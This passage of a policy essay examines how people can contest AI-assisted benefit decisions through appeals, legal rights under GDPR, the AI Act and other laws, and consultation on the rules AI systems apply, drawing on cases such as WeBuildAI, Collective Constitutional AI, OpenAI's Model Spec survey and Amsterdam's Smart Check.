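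*Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* (Lyons, Miller and Velloso, 2023) found that people who wanted more control over their lives had a stronger preference for human review. Participants valued interaction with the reviewer because it would let them influence the reviewer and make sure the reviewer understood them. Wanting to be understood is a good reason to prefer a human. Wanting influence is more problematic, because an agency that tried to satisfy it would appoint reviewers who were easy to persuade. The resulting appeals system would be popular, but it would pay many people who don't qualify.

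If a tenth of the wrongly refused and a tenth of the correctly refused appeal, 4,800 of the appeals come from people who were correctly refused. Reviewers who correct 120 wrongful refusals create as many errors as they fix if they also pay 2.5 per cent of those 4,800 people. For reviewers who correct only 40, the figure is 0.8 per cent. So deferential reviewers, who seldom change a decision, still need to be right when they do.

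Researchers disagree about how far people defer to software. In 2023 Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three Dutch experiments, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants followed an algorithm's advice no more readily than the same advice from a human expert. In one experiment, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the person's group, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants didn't show this bias, but they took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which may have made them more cautious.

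These results count against the idea that officials defer more to software than to people. They are less reassuring about appeals, because a reviewer who defers equally to a machine and to a senior colleague still defers. In a 2024 experiment by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova, 292 people made predictions using recommendations, which some of them could adjust. Those who could were less likely to do so when a recommendation was among the least accurate. A benefits reviewer who behaved like this would tend to leave the worst refusals unchanged.

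In a 2022 article, the legal and policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies can make flawed systems look acceptable. He proposes that agencies produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they rely on it.

All three pieces of research concern people who check or use a machine's output. An appeal differs because the claimant may supply a fact the machine never had. If a claimant explains that her examination fell in a good month, the reviewer has a reason to disagree with the software even if he couldn't have judged the original evidence better. This should make deference less of a problem in appeals than in routine oversight, especially where the claimant has spoken to the reviewer. Researchers could test this directly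 by giving reviewers the same wrong refusal with and without a statement from the claimant.

The agency could also measure how often its own reviewers defer to the system. It might slip 100 refusals it knows are wrong into their ordinary work. If they overturn only 20, the agency can tell which row of the table applies to it. It could then try hiding the system's conclusion until reviewers have written down their own. Virginia Tech does something similar with applicants' essays. According to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), the university pairs a human reader with an AI scoring system and uses disagreements between them to trigger further steps.

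Reviewers need to be independent as well as attentive. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that they need an irrevocable right to see the record, and that the organisation whose decision is being challenged shouldn't choose which cases they may hear. For a private company, it suggests a separate internal appeals unit with an ombudsman, tribunal or regulator above it.

Health insurance offers a rough comparison. If a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Refusals by the private insurers that run Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, and by insurers in the marketplaces for individual insurance get no such automatic medical review. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that in 2025 the largest insurers reversed 67 per cent of appealed refusals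 in Medicare Advantage, 47 per cent in Medicaid and 43 per cent in the marketplaces. These figures cover only those insurers' standard, non-urgent requests, so the 67 per cent doesn't show a fall from 2024.

A federal inspector general's office has suggested that insurers check their own refusals more carefully when they know an outsider will see them. Centene's figures fit this. It reversed over 90 per cent of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, compared with 54 per cent in the marketplaces. UnitedHealth's figures fit less well, because it reversed 81 per cent in Medicaid, where outside review isn't automatic. The three programmes also cover different patients and treatments, so the suggestion is plausible but unproven.

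Automatic referral also spares tired claimants a second appeal. Suppose 200 wrongly refused people appeal, and deferential reviewers correct 40 of the errors and reject the other 160 appeals. If an independent body then looks at every rejected appeal and catches half of the remaining errors, it corrects 80 more. That brings the total to 120, as many as good reviewers would correct without a second stage. But the body would have to read almost 5,000 files to find those 80 errors, and it could do nothing for the 1,800 people who never appealed.

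### Deadlines and remedies

A correct decision is of little use if it arrives after an eviction. In 2026 the time limit for an ordinary advance-approval decision in Medicare Advantage fell from 14 days to 7. The median was already about one day, but KFF notes that insurers need to publish only averages and medians. An insurer that decided 60 per cent of requests within a day and left the rest for a month would still report a median of a day or less. An agency should therefore publish how many cases miss the deadline.

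These limits apply to first decisions. Appeals have two deadlines, one for the claimant and one for the agency. A short limit for claimants shuts out people who are ill or need time to find a document. A short limit for the agency encourages reviewers to accept the system's decision, since agreeing is quicker than investigating. What happens when the agency is late matters more than the exact number of days. The agency saves money by being slow if the refusal stays in force until it replies. Requiring provisional payments after 60 days would make delay cost the agency money, though it may never recover payments to people who turn out not to qualify.

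*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* lists review, correction, reconsideration and a rerun of the procedure among the remedies a person might seek when contesting a decision. A rerun alone won't help if the system gets the same file and applies the same rule. A claimant whose record was wrong needs the agency to correct it, decide again and pay her what she missed. Any other offices that copied the record need the correction too, or she may have to contest the same error again in a decision about her housing.

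*Beyond Explanation* treats an appeal body that can't provide a remedy as a failure of contestation, even if it is formally open to everyone. This seems right, and it applies to ombudsmen who can only make recommendations and chatbots that can only express sympathy. People in the Swedish experiments on school closures responded well to having a say over the details, so an appeal body may be popular even if it can't provide a remedy. An agency that judges its appeals by satisfaction surveys might therefore never notice the lack of a remedy.

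### When the same mistake recurs

Correcting one decision at a time leaves the cause of the errors in place. Suppose 500 of the 2,000 wrongful refusals happen because the system treats a single medical examination as typical of people whose pain comes and goes. If these claimants appeal and win as often as the others, they will account for 30 of the 120 successful appeals. An agency that spots the pattern can reopen the affected cases and correct the other 470, bringing the total number of corrected refusals to 590. That is almost as many as if it had persuaded half of the wrongly refused claimants to appeal, and fixing the cause also prevents the same errors the following year.

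The appeals would then cost about $2,500 per correction instead of $12,500. Even if reopening the affected files cost another $1.5 million, each correction would cost about $5,100.

To spot the pattern, somebody has to record why each appeal succeeded and compare the reasons. They also need the power to change the system, which the tribunal that heard Robodebt appeals lacked. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* therefore calls for a visible route from appeal decisions to policy changes, as well as individual remedies.

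Appeals are also a biased sample of the mistakes. A fault that mostly affects people too frightened or ill to appeal may never appear in them. Under traditional Medicare in 2022, KFF reports, people appealed 19.6 per cent of refusals for ambulance transport and won 26.3 per cent of those appeals. For medical equipment such as power wheelchairs, they appealed 1.5 per cent of refusals and won 63.9 per cent of those appeals. Someone who counted only appeals would have looked for mistakes in the ambulance decisions. This is another reason for the agency to also audit a random sample of unchallenged refusals.

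Publishing usable figures helps outsiders find what the agency overlooks. American insurers in several programmes must now publish the percentage of refusals they reverse on appeal, but not the number of appeals. As KFF points out, an insurer that reports zero may have rejected every appeal or received none. The federal government proposed in 2026 to require the counts. Massachusetts had gone further in 2025 by making insurers submit detailed figures for each type of treatment. It then barred them from requiring advance approval for many services, including some they had nearly always approved, such as physiotherapy. The state used data on ordinary requests as well as contested ones, and the reform helped patients who had never complained.

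### What the law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. It allows them only where they are necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises them. In the first two cases, the person has at least the rights to human intervention, to express a point of view and to contest the decision. A benefits agency would normally rely on a law that authorises the decision. That law must contain suitable safeguards, but the article doesn't list them. The rules are stricter for health data, which any disability claim involves.

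The Court of Justice of the European Union has interpreted these rights fairly generously. In SCHUFA (2023), a case about a German credit-scoring company, it held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. So an organisation can't avoid Article 22 simply by having an official act on a score from someone else's software. Dun & Bradstreet Austria (2025) arose after a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that people can demand an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that handing over a formula isn't enough. If a company pleads trade secrecy, a regulator or court must weigh the competing interests.

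Article 22 may change under the amendments that EU governments are negotiating.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets people ask for a clear explanation when an organisation bases a seriously harmful decision about them on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 is broader than Article 22 of the GDPR because it applies even if a human made the final decision, but it doesn't include a right of appeal. Under the original timetable, it would apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's main rules on high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits and hiring. That delay would weaken the right to an explanation, which depends on the high-risk category.

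Britain has moved towards allowing more automated decisions and relying on safeguards afterwards. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 with rules that generally permit significant automated decisions, provided people receive information about them and can make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain on decisions that use sensitive data, including health data. A decision counts as automated if no human was meaningfully involved, so the rules should still apply when an official simply approves whatever the system produces.

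From January 2027, California's privacy regulations generally require businesses that use software to make significant decisions, such as those about jobs or loans, to let people opt out. A business can avoid this requirement by offering an appeal to a human reviewer who understands the system's output, considers what the affected person submits and has the authority to change the decision. In effect, the business can give people a voice in place of some decision control. The regulations don't apply to public agencies.

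American health insurers have more specific duties. Since January 2026, many have had to give a specific reason when they refuse advance approval, California Insider reports. None of these laws ensures that many people will appeal, and the European and British rights apply equally whether 2 per cent of an agency's refused claimants appeal or half do.

### What each view would demand

For someone who thinks good outcomes are enough, an appeals system's benefits must justify its cost. On this view, an agency that values a correction at $10,000 should close an appeals office that spends $12,500 on each one, unless the office also uses appeals to find recurring faults. The agency should also favour measures that don't depend on the claimant, such as automatic second reviews, and spend its whole budget on them if they correct more errors. A system in which nobody can appeal would be acceptable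 if the agency had a better way of finding its mistakes.

Someone who thinks people are owed a hearing would reject that system however well it worked. But claimants can waive their hearings, so a low appeal rate is a serious worry only if those who didn't appeal hadn't really chosen to waive theirs, for example because they never opened the letter or were afraid of the agency. The agency would have to find out why people didn't appeal, perhaps by telephoning a few hundred of them.

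Under this view, deferential reviewers also fail claimants. A claimant whose reviewer made up his mind before reading her statement didn't get a hearing, even if she was among the 48,000 people who don't qualify. Relying on individual remedies is less of a problem, since an agency that properly hears and answers every appellant has done its duty to them even if it never looks for patterns.

That would not satisfy anyone who values voice as a check on outcomes. On this view, the agency's main failure in the 10 per cent case is knowing so little about the other 1,800 people it wrongly refused. It would need to question a sample of those who did not appeal, publish the reasons for successful appeals and let outsiders look for common causes. In exchange, it could reasonably give each claimant less individual attention.

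Individual appeals work best for disputes about facts. In the Amsterdam study, Yurrita and colleagues build on earlier findings that people also want to challenge a system's goals, its data sources and the use of automation at all. Even if a reviewer agrees that ten bad days a month should count as being unable to work, they usually still have to apply a rule that requires fifteen.

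## Designing consultation on the rules an AI applies

Suppose the benefits agency's rule requires fifteen bad days a month, and 3,000 claimants a year have between ten and fourteen. Even if they all appeal to careful, independent reviewers, they should all lose, because the AI system applied the rule correctly. Only a changed rule would help them, and consultation lets people in their position argue for a change.

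Consultation can't replace appeals. A panel of claimants might persuade the agency to require only ten days in bed, but the panel doesn't know how many days a particular woman spends there. Consultation can't replace elections either, because the people an agency consults usually can't remove officials who ignore them, and because other people also have to live with the rules and pay for them.

What a consultation achieves depends on who takes part, when, and which questions they answer. It also depends on how the organisers combine conflicting answers, whether the authority has to respond, and what would count as a change.

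### Four consultations

In 2019 Min Kyung Lee and colleagues published WeBuildAI, a method that lets people build an algorithm together. They tried it with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that takes surplus food from donors to organisations that feed people. Staff, volunteers, donors and recipients compared pairs of organisations that might receive a donation, which differed in factors such as distance and local poverty. The researchers used each person's answers to build a model of their priorities. For each donation, every model ranked the possible recipients, and the algorithm combined the rankings as votes. *Power to the People?* (2022), a survey of participatory AI, cites the food service as a case where participants helped to build the algorithm itself.

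In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked Americans which principles a chatbot should follow. Participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on one another's. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that four of the researchers then turned this input into principles. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the resulting "constitution".

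OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey about the company's Model Spec, its public account of how its models should behave. Participants from 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four answers to each and explained their choices. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of an AI model that applied the Spec.

The fourth case is Smart Check, a system Amsterdam developed to choose which welfare applications officials should investigate. The city presented it to its Participation Council, which includes benefit recipients and their advocates. The council opposed it, but the city ran a pilot anyway. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw published an investigation of the project in June 2025.

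| Process | Who took part | Who had the final say | Documented effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeBuildAI | About two dozen people connected with the charity | Models of the participants, voting on each donation | In tests on past donations, more food went to poorer areas without much loss of efficiency. |
| Collective Constitutional AI | About 1,000 Americans | The researchers and Anthropic | The experimental model showed less social bias and was about as capable. Anthropic later added a principle on disability rights to the constitution of its commercial models. |
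| Model Spec survey | About 1,000 people | OpenAI | OpenAI clarified a rule on political content and did not adopt two popular proposals. |
| Smart Check | A council of 15 | The city | The council's objections did not stop the pilot. The city later dropped the system because it was biased and no better than caseworkers. |

### Who takes part, and when

Almost anyone might use a chatbot, so it made sense for Anthropic and OpenAI to consult a broad sample of people. A benefits agency that did the same would hear very little from claimants. If 2 per cent of adults have claimed a disability benefit, a representative sample of 1,000 would include about 20 of them, and perhaps two or three whose pain comes and goes. The agency should therefore sample claimants separately and include people it has refused, because its current rule best suits the people it pays.

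Whoever runs a consultation should also check whom its format excludes. Participants in OpenAI's consultation could explain their answers in their own languages but had to be able to read English, which the company acknowledges biased the sample. An hour-long online questionnaire would also exclude many people who are too ill to sit at a screen.

WeBuildAI's participants also chose how much weight each group's votes should have, and on average gave the most to the charity's staff. That may be sensible in a charity whose staff know the work well. In a benefits agency, the same weighting would favor the officials whose rules claimants might want to change.

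The food charity's participants could influence its algorithm from the start, whereas Amsterdam's council was commenting on a system the city had already chosen to develop. Early consultation leaves more options open, but people can't judge the results of a system that doesn't exist yet. Smart Check's pilot revealed biases that nobody could have identified from a description of its aims. An agency could consult on its aims before it builds anything and again on the results of a pilot, though the second consultation is worth holding only if the agency is still prepared to abandon the system.

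### Questions people can answer

More capable AI doesn't remove the need to ask people what its aims should be. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that intelligence can often substitute for detailed rules in subjects like mathematics, but doesn't determine how to trade off values that people disagree about. A vote can't show how often a benefits system makes mistakes, however, so the agency running it should measure that itself and tell people the result before asking what they think.

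Organisers also have to choose whether to ask people about general principles or particular cases. Anthropic's participants voted on statements about how an AI should behave, while OpenAI's judged specific answers. Cases are easier to understand and show people what a rule would do, but people who judge them one at a time may overlook the total effect. OpenAI notes, for example, that its participants gave their views on erotica without having to weigh them against children's safety. Similarly, people shown 100 imaginary claimants might want to pay 70 of them. If the budget covers only 50, their answers don't show which 20 they would refuse or whether they would rather pay higher taxes.

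Whoever writes the options can also limit what people can say. Language models generated all the answers that OpenAI's participants ranked. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) studied 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the models' responses did, so four model-written answers may not include the one a person wants.

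OpenAI tried to prevent this by having the model simulate different viewpoints and letting participants write their own criteria for a good answer. But Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) report in *CoVal* that participants didn't see one another's criteria, so only the person who wrote a criterion rated it. Anthropic's participants could vote on one another's ideas, which gave an unusual suggestion some chance of winning support.

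### Combining conflicting answers

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes Collective Constitutional AI as a kind of majority rule, because the principles most participants chose would also govern those who disagreed. Majority rule can be hard on a small group that depends on a rule more than others do.

Suppose the agency asks 1,000 claimants how it should assess pain. For 900 of them the pain is constant, and for 100 it comes and goes. They say whether they support each of two proposals:

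| Proposal | Constant pain | Pain that comes and goes | All 1,000 | First two shares multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One recent examination | 80% | 10% | 73% | 0.08 |
| An examination and a symptom diary | 65% | 90% | 67.5% | 0.585 |

The single examination wins if the agency counts everyone together. The diary wins easily if the agency multiplies the two groups' levels of support (0.65 × 0.90 = 0.585), because a proposal then needs some support from both groups. Polis, the online platform that Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used, can score statements roughly this way.

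Multiplying gives each group something close to a veto, even if its objection is a bad one. Polis also groups people by how they vote, not by who they are, so claimants whose pain comes and goes would not count as a group if they disagreed about most other things. The agency should choose its method before it sees any answers, so that officials can't pick the formula that produces the result they want.

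### Seeing how a decision was reached

People may accept a collective decision more readily if they can see where it came from. In the April 2026 experiment by Fulay and colleagues, every participant lost three votes, but those who had first seen a display of other participants' views trusted the process more. The participants were a politically balanced group of American online workers. Of these, 42 had both the display and an interview with an AI system, 48 had only the interview, 44 had only the display and 47 had neither.

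The display showed each interviewee as a small figure, positioned by how strongly a language model predicted that person supported the proposal. The model's predictions were right about 82 per cent of the time. Participants had to look at three people with different views, and could read and hear parts of those people's interviews. On average, they looked at about four profiles and listened to six minutes of audio.

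People who saw the display also thought others were more rational and deserved more respect. The display didn't measurably change their support for the proposals, so it seems to have helped people accept losing without persuading them that they were wrong.

The researchers later interviewed 22 participants. Some of those who'd had both the interview and the display saw the process as ordinary majority voting and accepted the result. Others wanted reasons as well, such as "a sentence or two about why it didn't pass". One said that majority support wasn't a reason, and that nobody had explained whether the policy would be good for business.

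People who had given an interview but couldn't see the display were more suspicious. They called the process a "black box", and one thought it might be rigged. They wanted to know who had voted for what and how their own answers had affected the result.

People who had only the display liked seeing how others voted, but one thought that interviewees' chance to speak "gave meat to their vote". Among people who had neither the display nor an interview, one wanted to know how the AI had been programmed. Another complained of having nothing to go on and said that even a percentage would have made the result more believable.

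However, the picture that reassured participants was selective. To make sure that everyone lost, the researchers invented the decisions and chose which profiles to display so that average support matched the announced result. Supporters of a $30 minimum wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it, and opponents saw the reverse. One participant correctly suspected that the percentages weren't real, but stopped worrying after hearing a genuine recording of their own interview.

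The experiment therefore shows that a visible process can win trust, but not that people can tell an honest account from a misleading one. A benefits agency could win the same trust by publishing only the claimants' stories that support its decision. Outsiders would need access to all the responses, with names removed, to check that the agency had represented them fairly.

### What summaries leave out

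A large agency might receive 20,000 written comments and use an AI system to summarise them. In May 2025 the British government announced that its AI tool Consult had sorted more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on regulating cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. The tool found nearly the same themes as officials did.

An earlier Australian trial went much worse. In 2024 the country's corporate regulator asked assessors to score summaries of submissions to a parliamentary inquiry, without telling the assessors that AI had written some. The human summaries scored 81 per cent and the AI summaries 47 per cent. The trial used a model from 2023, and current models are far better, so the result is weak evidence of how often a summary would contain mistakes today.

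But even an accurate summary has to leave things out. Hitzig and colleagues started with an average of about 15 criteria for each prompt in OpenAI's survey, then used a language model and human reviewers to cut them to at most four that were popular and compatible. They acknowledge that the short lists often reflect the dominant views among participants.

One prompt came from an imaginary manager who thought women were too emotional to lead and wanted to avoid hiring them without getting sued. The full list included one demand that the model state a clear moral objection and another that it keep a neutral, non-judgmental tone. The short list includes neither. Its instructions are to warn about legal risks, challenge the stereotype, mention the business case for women leaders and not encourage advertising jobs only to men. Someone who read only the short list wouldn't know that participants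 had disagreed about whether the model should condemn the manager.

The usual test of a summary might not reveal this loss. Hitzig and colleagues checked how well each version predicted how people would rank new answers. The short lists matched the crowd's overall ranking on 76 per cent of comparisons and the full lists on 75 per cent. Both predicted individual choices correctly only a little over 60 per cent of the time, where guessing would get 50.

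Summaries can also obscure a rare but important fact. The Australian welfare council's letter about income averaging in the Robodebt scheme explained what was wrong with hundreds of thousands of debts. A summary of common themes might have reduced it to one more complaint about how the department calculated debts. An agency should therefore have people look separately for any claim that, if true, would show a rule to be unlawful or mistaken, however few people make it.

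Participants in the experiment by Fulay and colleagues had similar worries. One feared that an AI might "change my words", and another wanted to be able to check summaries against transcripts. An agency could link every theme to the original comments and ask some of the people who wrote them whether the summary was fair. OpenAI didn't check its final proposals with its participants, and it admits that it may have misinterpreted them.

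### Consultation for show

Mona Sloane and three colleagues warned in a 2020 paper, *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, that organisations might engage in "participation washing", using people's involvement to make a system look fair or democratic when those people have little power over it. They distinguished participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People who label data or correct a system's mistakes help make it, often without pay or credit, but this doesn't give them a say in its purpose. Consultation can also be a way of extracting information if the organisation asks people once and never returns. They argued that participation serves justice only if it involves lasting relationships and a real share of power.

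The Model Spec survey is hard to judge by this standard. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) gives the wording of one rule before and after the survey. The Spec already allowed general persuasive political content that didn't manipulate particular people or groups. The new wording clarified that this meant content for a broad audience, whatever politician or party it concerned. Many participants wanted the model to write political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. A large share wanted it to write erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI had already intended to allow but postponed to do more work on safeguards.

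The clearest documented change clarified an existing rule, and OpenAI did not adopt the two proposals that would have gone further. The survey could still be genuine, because the participants hadn't considered the effects of mass political targeting, and OpenAI explained its refusal and published the survey data. But the company chose the prompts, had a model generate the answers, interpreted the responses and approved the changes. It also said that public input was less likely to change the Spec's highest-ranking rules, which users can't override.

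OpenAI reported that participants' rankings matched those of a model applying the Spec about 80 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence of public support than it may seem, because participants never read the Spec. OpenAI also notes that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the rules.

Organisers can make a sham consultation harder to stage by deciding in advance what would count as a change. A benefits agency could run 10,000 past claims under the old and new rules and publish how many results differ. If none do, the consultation changed only the wording. The effect on a chatbot is harder to measure. *C3AI* (2025) points out that nobody had yet investigated how far a model trained on a constitution follows each principle in it, so adding a principle doesn't prove that the model's behaviour has changed.

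A change made after consultation may also not last. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the document around five values in October 2026. Someone who took part in the 2025 survey would have to compare the versions to find out what happened to their suggestions. An authority could keep a public record of each proposal, the response to it and any later changes.

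The authority should also have to respond to the proposals it rejects. When American federal agencies make regulations, they generally have to answer significant public comments, and a court can send a regulation back if they fail to. This puts commenters in a stronger position than Amsterdam's council, whose objections the city could simply override, though it gives them no veto. Requiring a response would also reduce the resentment people feel when they think an authority has ignored them.

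### Two questions for claimants

Claimants could usefully decide what evidence the agency should collect about pain that comes and goes. In the earlier example, 500 of the AI system's 2,000 wrongful refusals happened because it treated a single examination as typical. The agency might find that a written diary and short phone calls on random days are about equally accurate and affordable. It could then let claimants with this kind of pain vote on which to use, and commit to the result.

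Claimants know things about the choice between phone calls and a diary that officials don't, such as whether they can write on a bad day or would sleep through a call. If 80 per cent of the 500 claimants would answer the calls but only 40 per cent would keep a diary, the calls would provide the missing evidence in about 400 cases and the diary in only 200. Other people have little reason to object, since neither method changes who is entitled to the benefit.

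But claimants alone could not settle whether the rule should require ten bad days a month or fifteen. Paying $12,000 a year to each of the 3,000 people between those limits would cost $36 million a year. That money would have to come from taxpayers or other services, so the decision also affects many people who will never claim.

The agency should still ask claimants about the number. They can describe what happens to someone who misses ten days of work every month, and legislators may not have considered how few employers would tolerate that. But an elected legislature should make the decision, and give its reasons if it rejects what the claimants proposed. If it keeps the limit at fifteen, the 3,000 will still lose their appeals, but they will know which legislators are responsible for the rule and can vote against them.
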